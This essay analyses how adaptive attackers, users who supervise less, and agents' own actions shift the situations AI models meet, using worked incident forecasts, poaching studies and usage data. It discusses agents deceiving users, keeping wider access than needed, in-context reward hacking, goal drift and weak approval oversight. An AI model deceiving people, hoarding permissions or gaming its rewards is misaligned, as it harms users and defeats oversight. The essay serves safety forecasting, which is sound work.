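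Attackers may also not calculate at all. Banks and colleagues call uncertainty about how an opponent decides "concept uncertainty" and suggest modeling a mix of several kinds of opponent. If a third of the fleet's attackers pick one of the three original contexts at random and the rest weigh costs, there are about 45 incidents before the fix and 14 after it. The mixture hardly changes the result here, but a larger share of random attackers would weaken the deterrence.

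### Where the cost distribution comes from

The range from 0 to 0.02G is made up, and the result depends on it. Banks and colleagues say the probability of each attacker action is the hardest quantity in the method to obtain, far harder than the chance that an attack succeeds or the defender's losses.

Suppose the developer has perfect logs, in which 49.5% of attack tasks go to unsupervised runs. The developer can infer only that 49.5% of attackers have costs below 0.0099G. If those attackers all have costs close to zero, they will all stay after the fix, and incidents will fall to 25 a day. If their costs all lie between 0.005G and 0.0099G, they will all leave, and there will be about one incident a day. The developer forecast 13 a day by assuming that costs are spread evenly. One set of logs, however large, can't show which distribution of costs is right.

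An analyst can also skip the attacker's reasoning and extrapolate from past counts, which works well until the defender changes something. Banks and colleagues describe a version that adds a small starting number to the count for each action and divides by the total. With 10,000 logged tasks, this again gives almost exactly 49.5% for both the old model and the repaired one, so it forecasts 25 incidents after the fix.

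McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, estimate an attack's value to the attacker as the chance of success times the gain, minus the chance of failure times the loss from failing, minus the cost of the attack. Every quantity is the attacker's own perception, which may be wrong. They also assume that attackers spread themselves across the profitable options in proportion to this value, instead of all picking the best one.

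Under that assumption, a security measure can increase the expected loss. In McGill and colleagues' invented chemical plant, the expected loss from attacks on one tank is $18,899 a year. Better access control raises it to $19,003, and better detection in the outermost zone, with warning signs, raises it to $19,248, because attackers shift to other ways of reaching the tank. Vehicle barriers, which block the most attractive attack, cut the loss to $2,935. McGill and colleagues hold the total number of attacks across all sites fixed, so attackers can move but never give up. They acknowledge that in reality this number would change too.

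Because attackers act on the failure rates they believe, the fleet's developer may have to wait for the full benefit of a repair. Until attackers notice that unsupervised runs fail half as often, they will attack as often as before, and incidents will stay at about 25 a day. Announcing the improvement might shorten the wait, but only if attackers believe the announcement.

### How attackers on AI systems differ

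Adversarial risk analysis developed around opponents such as terrorists and pirates, who get few chances and lose a lot if they fail. Someone attacking an AI system can often try again with almost nothing to lose. Suppose one stolen login can be used for five attacks. The cost per task is then at most 0.004G, which is less than the 0.0049G advantage that unsupervised runs still have after the fix. Every attacker therefore uses unsupervised runs both before and after the fix. The fix deters no one, and incidents fall from 100 to 50 only through the direct effect of the lower rate. Google expects attempts to become cheaper, which would weaken deterrence in the same way.

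An attacker can also do research easily by opening an account with the same AI model and seeing which requests work, whereas a terrorist group can rarely test a plan in full. In the two-target example, this would put q close to 1 and favour the split defence. An attacker who can't copy the victim's tools and settings will learn less, so a developer should put q lower for a company's private agents than for a public chatbot.

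The number of attackers changes what the probabilities mean. For a single terrorist group, a 49.5% chance expresses the defender's uncertainty, and the defender can't tell from one attack whether it was right. With thousands of independent attackers, 49.5% is a forecast of the share who will make that choice, and a developer who can recognise attacks in the logs can check it within days.

But attackers on AI systems are not independent when they share techniques. If someone publishes a kit that gives free access to unsupervised runs, everyone's cost drops at once. Suppose there is an even chance of this. Before the fix, the fleet has either 50 or 100 incidents a day, and the average forecast of 75 matches neither. After the fix, it has either 13 or 50. To represent this, the developer would first draw whether the kit exists in each round of the simulation, then draw the individual costs.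 Drawing each attacker's cost independently would hide the bad case almost entirely.

### Evidence from poachers

Poaching gives a rare chance to compare models of attackers with years of field records. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, studied ranger patrols in two Ugandan national parks from 2010 to 2016. They divided the parks into one-kilometre squares and recorded the distance rangers patrolled in each and the signs of poaching they found, mostly snares. Rangers find more snares where they search harder, so the researchers had to separate the effect of current patrols on detection from the effect of earlier patrols on poachers.

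More past patrolling was associated with less poaching in all eight combinations of park and period that Xu and colleagues tried. Raising past effort by one standard deviation lowered the odds of finding poaching by between 4% and 26%. Snares that rangers had found earlier had a larger effect than distance patrolled in six of the eight combinations. The researchers had expected this, because poachers rarely see rangers but do notice missing snares. The result fits the idea that attackers respond to the risk they perceive.

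The eight-out-of-eight result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the tables have no margins of error and the two parks may not be independent tests. Their yearly coefficients match to three decimal places for both past and current patrols, and two separate parks would rarely agree so closely.

Xu and colleagues also concluded that poachers moved to neighbouring squares, because poaching was more likely in a square when rangers had previously found more signs of it nearby. But that could also happen if a group of poachers worked one district for a season without fleeing patrols. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) contains a more direct test, which found more poaching in squares next to heavily patrolled ones. It used data from one of the same parks, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither study measured how many poachers gave up altogether.

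The field data support deterrence more clearly than they support any particular formula for how attackers choose. Researchers had often assumed that poachers are more likely to pick better targets, with probabilities that follow a fixed curve. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) describes an early version of this approach as "only partially successful" on real data from Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park. In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015), a model with no fixed formula predicted 655 recorded attacks there better than the standard model did.

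*Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared 41 models on the same park's records. The leading model of poachers' choices sometimes forecast almost certain attacks on 80% of the squares. A combination of decision trees, which sort squares with yes-or-no questions about features such as terrain and animal numbers, scored 3.5 times better. In a month-long field test, rangers who followed its forecasts found ten times as many signs of illegal activity as the historical average, including a cache of unset antelope snares.

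A month of good finds shows that the decision trees could locate poachers under patrols much like those in the records, but not that they could forecast where poachers would go if the patrols changed, which is what a developer planning a fix needs to know. Brown and Cox cite a similar problem in a US military programme for predicting political crises. Simple models that mostly repeated the previous period's outcome came close to the programme's accuracy targets but failed to predict the start or end of any conflict.

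For attacks on AI agents, the closest things to such records are the 43 hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub. Some of those attackers had researched their targets first, but the study counted only posted attacks. Nobody has counted the people who considered posting one and decided it wasn't worth the trouble, so we can learn little from the records about how much trouble an attack is for the attacker.

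## Users who adapt to what the model does

Developers know much more about ordinary users than about attackers, because honest users leave millions of sessions in the logs and have little reason to disguise them. These users reword their requests, hand over harder or riskier tasks, change how closely they supervise, and switch to another model or come back. Rewording mostly changes the deception rate within a context, while the other changes move tasks between contexts and so alter the contexts' weights.

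### Rewording requests

The best experiment on rewording prompts, the written instructions that a model works from, used image generators that are now obsolete. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2025), Jahani, Manning and colleagues describe a trial they ran in December 2023. Each of the 1,893 people in their final sample had at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture by typing prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus. Participants worked with one of three systems, chosen at random, and didn't know which: DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with the language model GPT-4 rewriting each prompt before it reached the image model.

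People using DALL-E 3 without rewriting came closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a computed similarity score, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. To find out how much of the gain came from the prompts, the researchers took the ones that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3 as well. With Q standing for the average score,

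gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

With unchanged prompts, the better model added 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The changed prompts added the other 49%, so a test that used only old prompts would have found about half of the improvement people got.

The share of the gain due to prompts is less certain than the share due to the model. The model effect comes from running the same prompts on two models, but the prompting effect comes from comparing prompts from two different groups of people, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 2% of the time. The margin of error for the prompting effect runs very roughly from 0.001 to 0.015, or from under a tenth of the gain to most of it.

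The split also depends on whether the analyst changes the model or the prompts first. Jahani and colleagues found no measurable gain when they ran the new prompts on the old model, so an analyst who changed the prompts first would credit nearly all of the gain to the model. Either order is valid, but a developer who has only old prompts and a new model needs the one that Jahani and colleagues used, which changes the model first.

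GPT-4's rewriting of users' prompts removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often by adding details the users didn't want. So a developer can also change the model's inputs, even if users do nothing different.

For text models the evidence is observational. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations in 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The biggest change was a rise of 14.9 percentage points in prompts that left the requested action for the model to work out. The image users had instead spelled out more. Leaving more unsaid gives the model more room to choose what to do, which could change how often it misbehaves, though Šekrst and Karlić didn't measure that. They also compared different people in the two years, and people who share their chats may not be typical.

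Individual users seem to settle quickly into a few ways of phrasing requests. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 sessions from 7,955 users of a free chatbot site. Users settled within a handful of sessions, and phrases from their earliest sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often than others. But they started to experiment again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If that holds for later models, users' phrasing in the first days after a release is a poor guide to their later phrasing, and a staged release has to last long enough for users to settle.

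Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024 and found even less individual change. A typical user's messages became 6–10% more complex, and the share of completed tasks rose by 0–2%. The whole population changed about three times as much over the same period, because newcomers differed from people who had joined earlier.

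These results contrast with the image experiment, where people changed their prompts enough to matter in under half an hour. Incentives probably explain much of the difference. Jahani's participants had a fixed target, instant feedback and money at stake, while someone asking Copilot for a fact has no reason to try ten versions of a prompt. Programmers who use an agent all day are somewhere in between, perhaps closer to Jahani's participants.

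### Handing over harder tasks

The work people gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed noticeably between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying it or running data pipelines, rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimated that the average task's price on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%, though it treats these prices as coarse.

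The growth in sessions spent operating software matters most for risk, because mistakes in a live deployment reach customers, while a reviewer can still catch errors in draft code. An estimator with a single "coding" context would miss this change because it counts both kinds of session as coding.

Those 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each. The figures therefore describe a changing group of users and can't show whether the same person brought harder work in April than in October. In ordinary chat, use shifted the other way. Anthropic (2026), in a March report on how people learn to use its models, found that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on its chat site in three months. It attributes part of the change to new casual users, and part of the matching fall in coursework to school holidays.

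People also sort their tasks between models. Among paying users of the chat site, the share of conversations that went to Opus, then Anthropic's strongest class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points for every additional $10 in the hourly wage of the job the task belonged to. Among developers using the API, it rose by 2.8 points. So when a stronger model is released, users move their more valuable tasks to it and leave the older model with easier work. The older model's incident rate may then fall even though the model hasn't changed.

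### Supervising less, or differently

The most direct evidence on supervision is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction anyway.

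Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agent actions through its API on the simplest tasks, and in 67% on the most complex ones. A user who starts to delegate bigger jobs will therefore probably also check a smaller share of the steps, and a risk forecast that adjusts for only one of these changes will be too low.

How much the lost supervision matters depends on how good it was. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, which suggests that many of them click without reading. They take plans more seriously and reject 39% of them. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session and replaced one permission request with one for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

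The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Even so, the result casts some doubt on using "supervised" as a label for a context. In the invented fleet, unread approvals in 1% of supervised coding sessions increased incidents by a third, and the real share of sessions with unread approvals could be far higher.

An interested human can also end up following the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. The decisions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily an error. But an expert's presence in a session is weak evidence that the expert made the decisions.

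Supervision can also change without any decision by users. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans ran in auto mode, where an automated classifier reviews each action in place of the user, unless the user had set another default. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown the testers, so the change may well have made those sessions safer. But the effect on deception is harder to guess, because a classifier that checks for destructive commands may not detect an agent's false account of its work.

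### Experience, or survival

The rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% could happen without any user changing their behavior, so it may not reflect growing trust. Suppose that of 1,000 new users, 200 always use automatic approval and 800 never do. If 60 of the 200 and 90 of the 800 stay for 750 sessions, automatic approvers make up 40% of the remaining users. This requires them to be only about 2.7 times as likely to stay as the others.

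Selection of this kind is probably strong here. Anthropic's chart covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the company published it the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Anthropic raises the same issue about its chat site, where people with at least six months' experience have a conversation success rate about 3 percentage points higher than newer users doing the same tasks. It can't observe people who tried the product a year ago and gave up, so it can't tell how much of the difference comes from learning and how much from less successful users leaving.

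Whether people grow more trusting with practice or careful people simply leave matters little for today's risk, since a session on automatic approval carries the same risk whoever runs it. It does matter for a forecast. If people grow more trusting, each group of newcomers will supervise less over time, and a better model may speed this up. If careful people leave, a better model that persuades them to stay could raise the average level of supervision. Following the same people over time would help distinguish the two explanations.

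Anthropic has similar data on its own staff, who are probably less free to stop using its models. From August to December 2025, their success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The fall suggests that users adapted, though Anthropic's employees are not typical users and the models also changed over those months.

Anthropic also reports a trend in the length of turns. The median is about 45 seconds and has barely changed, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A developer who watched only the median would have missed this growth. One in a thousand is also the share of unsupervised runs in the invented fleet.

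The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, the curve would have jumped at each launch, and it suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. This is a good argument against capability having an instant effect, but a weak one against the models being the cause. If users need weeks to trust a new model, a sudden improvement will gradually change what they let it do, and the effects of several releases in a few months can merge into one continuous rise. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which makes any jump look more gradual.

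The changing mix of users also makes the curve harder to interpret. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, while the number of users doubled. If the new users brought as many turns as the existing users but no long ones, the top thousandth of all turns would be the top five-hundredth of the existing users' turns, and the measured length would fall even if nobody had become more cautious. The newsletter Latent Space pointed to a rebound when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which would count against a perfectly smooth trend. To find out what the models contributed, Anthropic would need to give some users a new model and keep similar users on the old one.

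### Leaving and coming back

Evidence is scarcest on users who leave a product, because they no longer appear in its logs. Zhu and colleagues found that users who tried more varied phrasing early on tended to stay longer, but they can't tell whether varying the phrasing made users stay or whether keen users are more likely to do both.

When users leave, a developer's own figures can become misleading. Suppose that half of the fleet's 1,000 unsupervised runs go to a competitor whose model deceives people in 2% of such runs. The developer's incidents fall from 28.9 to 23.9 a day, while the competitor's rise by 10. The developer would see an improvement even though total incidents had risen by 5 a day. If the users come back after a few months, the developer's figures will rise again with no change in its model.

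Departures also affect which failures remain visible. Users who catch a model lying are more likely to leave than users who never notice the lie. Complaints may therefore dwindle even if the model still deceives the remaining users at the same rate.

### When a safer model raises the risk

In the invented fleet, a new model that halved every deception rate would produce about as much deception overall as the old one if coders stopped supervising 3,000 of their daily sessions. But they might trust it enough to move 9,000 sessions, or 0.9% of all tasks, from supervised coding to unsupervised runs.

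| Deployment context | Tasks a day, before | Tasks a day, after | Incidents, old model | Incidents, new model on old weights | Incidents, new model on new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 900,000 | 900,000 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Supervised coding | 99,000 | 90,000 | 9.9 | 4.95 | 4.5 |
| Unsupervised runs with credentials | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| All tasks | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 28.9 | 14.45 | 59 |

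The old weights predict that risk will halve, to 14.45 incidents per million tasks. It doubles instead, to 59. The same method that Jahani and colleagues used for their images splits the change:

R(new) − R(old) = Σ w_old × (r_new − r_old) + Σ (w_new − w_old) × r_new

The model effect is 14.45 − 28.9 = −14.45, and the shift effect is 59 − 14.45 = +44.55. They add up to the rise of 30.1.

The size of each effect again depends on which change is counted first. If users had moved first, with the old model still in place, risk would have risen from 28.9 to 118, a shift effect of +89.1. The new model would then have cut it to 59, a model effect of −59. A developer advertising its model could quote −59, and a critic could quote the shift effect of +44.55 from the other order, and both would have the arithmetic right. With the shifted weights, the new model would have to cut every rate to about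 a quarter of the old one to keep risk at 28.9.

The example assumes that a session starts to fail at the unsupervised rate as soon as its user stops watching, but users may well hand over their safest sessions first. If the 9,000 sessions that moved fail only once in 2,000 tasks, they add 4.5 incidents, for a total of 18.5, compared with 28.9 before. Risk rises only if they fail more often than about once in 600 tasks. The example is also weaker if supervision was poor, because someone who always clicked approve without reading lost very little protection by switching approvals off.

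Moving 9,000 sessions means moving 9% of supervised coding. New and experienced Claude Code users differ by 20 percentage points in their use of automatic approval, more than twice that share, so a shift of this size is plausible. But users on automatic approval can still interrupt the model, and many of these sessions have no important credentials, so most would not belong in the fleet's worst context.

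### Lessons from seat belts

Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety standards had saved no lives overall, because drivers who felt better protected took more risks. He thought the standards may have saved some people inside cars while causing more pedestrian deaths. Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with the theory of risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to return to a level of risk they accept. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on safety measures that misfire in groups of AI agents, cites work linking helmet rules in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

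The evidence that people offset safety measures by taking more risks is disputed. In a 2003 study of seat-belt use across the United States, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that belts saved fewer lives than the government had estimated, but they found no significant sign that belts made people drive carelessly. Many safety measures work about as well as their designers hoped, so users don't always cancel out an improvement.

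Wilde's theory also predicts a smaller increase in risk than the one in the fleet example. If users took the whole benefit of the new model as extra convenience, about 2,900 sessions would move and risk would return to 28.9. Risk would reach 59 only if users added more risk than the new model had removed.

Users can overshoot even when they act rationally. Suppose that checking a session costs a user $1 of their time and a deception costs them $150. Unsupervised, the old model deceives in 1 task in 100, for an expected loss of $1.50, so the user checks, which cuts the rate to 1 in 10,000. The new model deceives in 1 task in 200 when unsupervised, for an expected loss of 75 cents, so checking is no longer worth $1. The user stops checking and is better off by about 25 cents per task, but the chance of a deception has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. If some of the harm falls on a customer,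 as some fell on pedestrians in Peltzman's study, the user has even less reason to check.

A driver who trusts a seat belt and drives faster saves perhaps a few minutes on a journey, while someone who stops supervising an agent can get back most of a working day. This is one reason to expect users to respond more strongly to safer AI than drivers do to safer cars, though nobody has measured it. Total deception in unsupervised runs increases if the number of runs grows by a larger factor than the deception rate falls. In the fleet, the rate halved and the number of runs rose tenfold.

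### When users notice misconduct

The same mechanism can work in a developer's favour. Suppose the next model is worse and deceives people in 1 unsupervised run in 50 instead of 1 in 100, while the other rates stay the same. Using the old weights, the forecast is 38.9 incidents a day. But if users notice and bring 800 of the 1,000 unsupervised runs back under supervision, the total is about 23, which is lower than with the previous model. Bringing back just over half of the runs is enough to make the total lower.

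I know of no study that has followed users after they caught a model misbehaving.

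## Agents whose actions decide what they meet next

Attackers and users change the mix of situations a model faces. An agent also changes that mix during a task, because each action partly determines what it will face next. For example, it may delete a file and have to finish the task without it, or ask for a password and have it for the rest of the task.

Researchers describe such a run as a chain. At each step, the agent's situation and action together determine the probability of each possible next situation. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, which for an AI agent means the model together with the software that runs it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the formal version, a Markov decision process.

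An agent's occupancy is the share of its steps that it spends in each situation while it follows its own policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, calculate it by taking the probability of each situation at every step and averaging over the T steps of the run. With d for occupancy and r for the chance that the agent deceives people in a single step, the expected number of deceptions in a run is

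T × Σ (d × r), summed over all situations.

This is the earlier weighted average with the occupancy d in place of the context weight. But d depends on how every tool and user would respond to the agent, which is usually too complicated to calculate. Ross and colleagues conclude that one can only sample d by running the policy.

### Gaining access and keeping it

Suppose an agent works for 100 steps. At each step it has a 0.1% chance of gaining wider access to the company's systems, and once it has the access it keeps it. The chance that it has the access at step t is 1 − 0.999^t, so on average it has the access for 4.9% of its steps. If the chance per step is 0.2%, the average rises to 9.5%.

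Suppose the agent deceives people in 1 step in 100,000 with ordinary access and in 1 step in 1,000 with wider access. A thousand runs produce an average of 5.8 deceptions if the chance of gaining wider access is 0.1%, and 10.4 if it is 0.2%. Two models with the same deception rate as each other in each situation can therefore differ in risk by almost 80%.

A test of single situations would miss this. The tester would give both models the same examples of work with ordinary and wider access, and their deception counts would match. The test wouldn't count requests for access as failures, since asking isn't deception and is often the right thing to do. Old logs don't help either, because they record situations that an earlier model's actions led to.

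Running both models through whole tasks would reveal the difference, provided that the tools respond as they would in real use. The first model gains access in 9.5% of its runs and the second in 18.1%. With about 130 runs of each, the gap would be two standard errors. A tester who watched only ten runs of the first model would have a 37% chance of never seeing it gain access. The first model has access in 4.9% of its steps on average, because about one run in ten has it for about half its steps and the rest never have it.

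According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), agents often choose a tool with wide permissions when a narrower one would do. The paper also explains that companies don't lock permissions down because the ones an agent needs change with the user's requests. An agent that only reads a code repository needs no right to change it, but the user may next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires that right, and then to work in another repository. Each grant is reasonable when the user makes it, but the agent keeps them all unless somebody takes them back.

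### When small errors compound

Researchers met this problem earlier in imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a learner departs from the expert's choices at a rate of ε per step in the situations the expert visited. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, rather than Tε, because errors can compound.

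A learner that copies a careful driver has recordings of only the situations that a careful driver gets into. One bad turn of the wheel can put the learner off the road, where it has no examples to copy, and it may then make a mistake at every remaining step. The damage is greatest when the mistakes come early. If ε averages 0.1% over 100 steps but all the error falls on the first step, the learner has a 10% chance of making mistakes on all 100 steps, which gives 10 expected mistakes. The figure would be 4.9 if the error were spread evenly, and 0.1 if one mistake didn't lead to others. The calculation is the same as in the access example, because a learner that can't get back to the road is like an agent that never gives up its access.

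In 2006, Kääriäinen found that expected mistakes grow quadratically with sequence length for a system that predicts each item from its own previous output. Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes in 100 steps at an error rate of 0.1%. Language models also build on their own output when they write.

If mistakes are easy to undo, the extra loss grows in proportion to the run's length rather than quadratically. Ross and colleagues proved that if a single mistake adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over right afterwards, the extra loss over a run of T steps is at most uTε. For a driver who is back in lane within a few steps, u is small. In this formula, ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself reaches, so a developer can't measure it from the expert's recordings.

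The access example shows the same contrast. In the middle column the agent keeps its access, while in the right-hand column it has a 10% chance of losing access at each step, perhaps because permissions expire.

| Steps in the run | Expected steps with wider access, if the agent keeps it | Expected steps with wider access, if it has a 10% chance per step of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
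| 200 | 18.8 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 9.8 |

When the access is permanent, doubling the length of the run almost quadruples the exposure. A tenfold increase in length multiplies exposure by 75 instead of 100, because the share of steps with access can't exceed 100%. When the access lapses, doubling the length roughly doubles the exposure. A developer who plans longer runs should therefore look most carefully at changes that nothing reverses, such as passwords without an expiry date.

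Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner adds those examples to its training data. After several rounds, it has trained on the situations its own actions lead to. In a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., learners trained this way did better than those trained with earlier methods.

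Foster and colleagues later found that a learner can do better with recordings alone than the original result suggested. Ross and Bagnell had assumed a fixed error rate, whereas Foster and colleagues fixed the number of complete expert runs used for training. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner uses one rule for all steps and a suitable training objective, the learner's shortfall grows at worst in proportion to run length, even where mistakes are hard to undo. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall can again grow with the square of run length. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, scored so that long and short runs had the same maximum, the shortfall didn't grow with run length.

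That is reassuring for a system that copies good demonstrations of its actual job, but we can infer much less from it about an agent whose users keep giving it work that nobody has demonstrated.

### Where language models end up

Pan, Jones and colleagues gave an early description of these loops in language models in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). One of their agents wrote posts to attract attention online. When it could read its earlier posts, it made the next ones more controversial, which raised both engagement and toxicity. Only the model's input changed between posts, not its weights, so a test of one post from a fresh start would have missed the problem.

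The best-known example is two copies of one model talking to each other. For the Claude Opus 4 system card, a report published with the model in May 2025, Anthropic ran 200 such conversations of 30 turns each, with very open prompts. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. By turn 30, most had moved on to cosmic unity, and commonly to Sanskrit, emoji (one transcript contained 2,725 spirals) or empty messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said it emerged without intentional training.

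How often the model reached this state depended on how long the conversation lasted. Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before reaching the state. In automated safety tests, where the model had a set task or role, it still entered the state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

Anthropic repeated the experiment for its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, with 200 conversations for each of several models. Claude Opus 4.1 ended in the blissful state 32% of the time, and models from the 4.5 generation onward never did. Opus 4.6 ended 57% of its conversations by trading single emoji, and Mythos Preview ended 55% of them in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. A forecast for Mythos Preview based on Opus 4.1's conversations would have given almost a third of the weight to an ending that no longer occurred, and none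 to the most common new one.

One proposed explanation is that each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of the other's tone. If a tendency grew by 10% a turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns, though each reply would look normal next to the one before it.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for end states more systematically. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model, and represented the content and style of each reply as a list of 384 numbers. Replies from different models started close together and moved apart, and each model's debates with itself tended to end in their own region. The researchers found the same pattern when they didn't assign sides and when they repeated some of the debates.

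Ko and Geiping's measure of how separate these regions are is weaker than it looks. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies, and they treat any value above one as separation. But the distance includes the model's own spread, so the value always exceeds one. Two models with identical end regions would score two, and four of the eight models scored less than that. The repeated debates, which finished in similar places, are better evidence.

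When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku's partners shifted towards its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. So the situations an agent meets also depend on which other agents a company deploys with it, and testing each agent alone would miss this.

### Long runs with a job to do

Open-ended chat is an unusual use of a model, and having a task might keep an agent from drifting. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated trading firm. The agent's standing instructions were to maximise profit, while messages and news put pressure on it to invest in low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its goal over 30 steps. All the newer models tested kept to the goal, apart from minor fluctuations.

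The researchers then gave the newer models a record of GPT-4o-mini's 30 drifting steps, as if it were their own past, and had them continue for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not drifted on their own, generally made the drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Only the history had changed, since the instructions and the market were the same as before. A language model's situation therefore includes everything in the transcript so far, and an estimator who groups steps by task and permissions may be combining very different cases.

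A model's own past actions can have the same effect. When Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote the instructions to favour low emissions, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

In these experiments, the newer models often failed in a situation they didn't reach on their own. A company could put them there by accident, for instance by having a cheap model start long jobs and a stronger one finish them. It is hard to say how often this would cause trouble, because the takeover test used a single record of one old model drifting and ran each newer model ten times. In a second simulation, of an emergency room, the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

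Failures in long runs don't seem to build up evenly. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes the assumption that each step fails independently of the others as a useful starting point that the evidence often contradicts. Its clearest counterexample is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a "meltdown" loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses didn't coincide with the model running out of room for its history.

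This resembles the access example, where most runs are fine and a few are bad for a long time. A developer therefore needs many complete runs to estimate occupancy, since extra steps from the same run add little information about how often runs go wrong.

Chen and colleagues also describe how the agent's software can change the agent's situation. When a transcript grows too long, the software replaces it with a summary. A summary written to preserve what the task needs may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up lately. The agent then works without the rule, even though no misbehaviour occurred at the step where it was dropped.

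Agents that keep a memory across tasks can drift much more slowly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, though no single interaction showed a detectable anomaly. The survey treats the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate because it depends on how varied the agent's real experience is.

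### Training that rewards a change of inputs

In all these cases, the change in situations could be a side effect, but training can also reward a system for changing its own inputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave the name auto-induced distributional shift to a change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes. For example, a news recommender that developers score on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

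An incentive to change the inputs is *present* if doing so would raise the score. It is *revealed* if the training method can detect it, and otherwise hidden. A system *pursues* the incentive if it learns to act on it, which may not happen even when the incentive is revealed, because the behavior may be too hard to learn.

Krueger and colleagues built very simple tests for whether a training method reveals the incentive. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its previous choice or defect against it. Cooperating loses it half a point now and earns it a full point at the next step. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its score on the present step, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it did.

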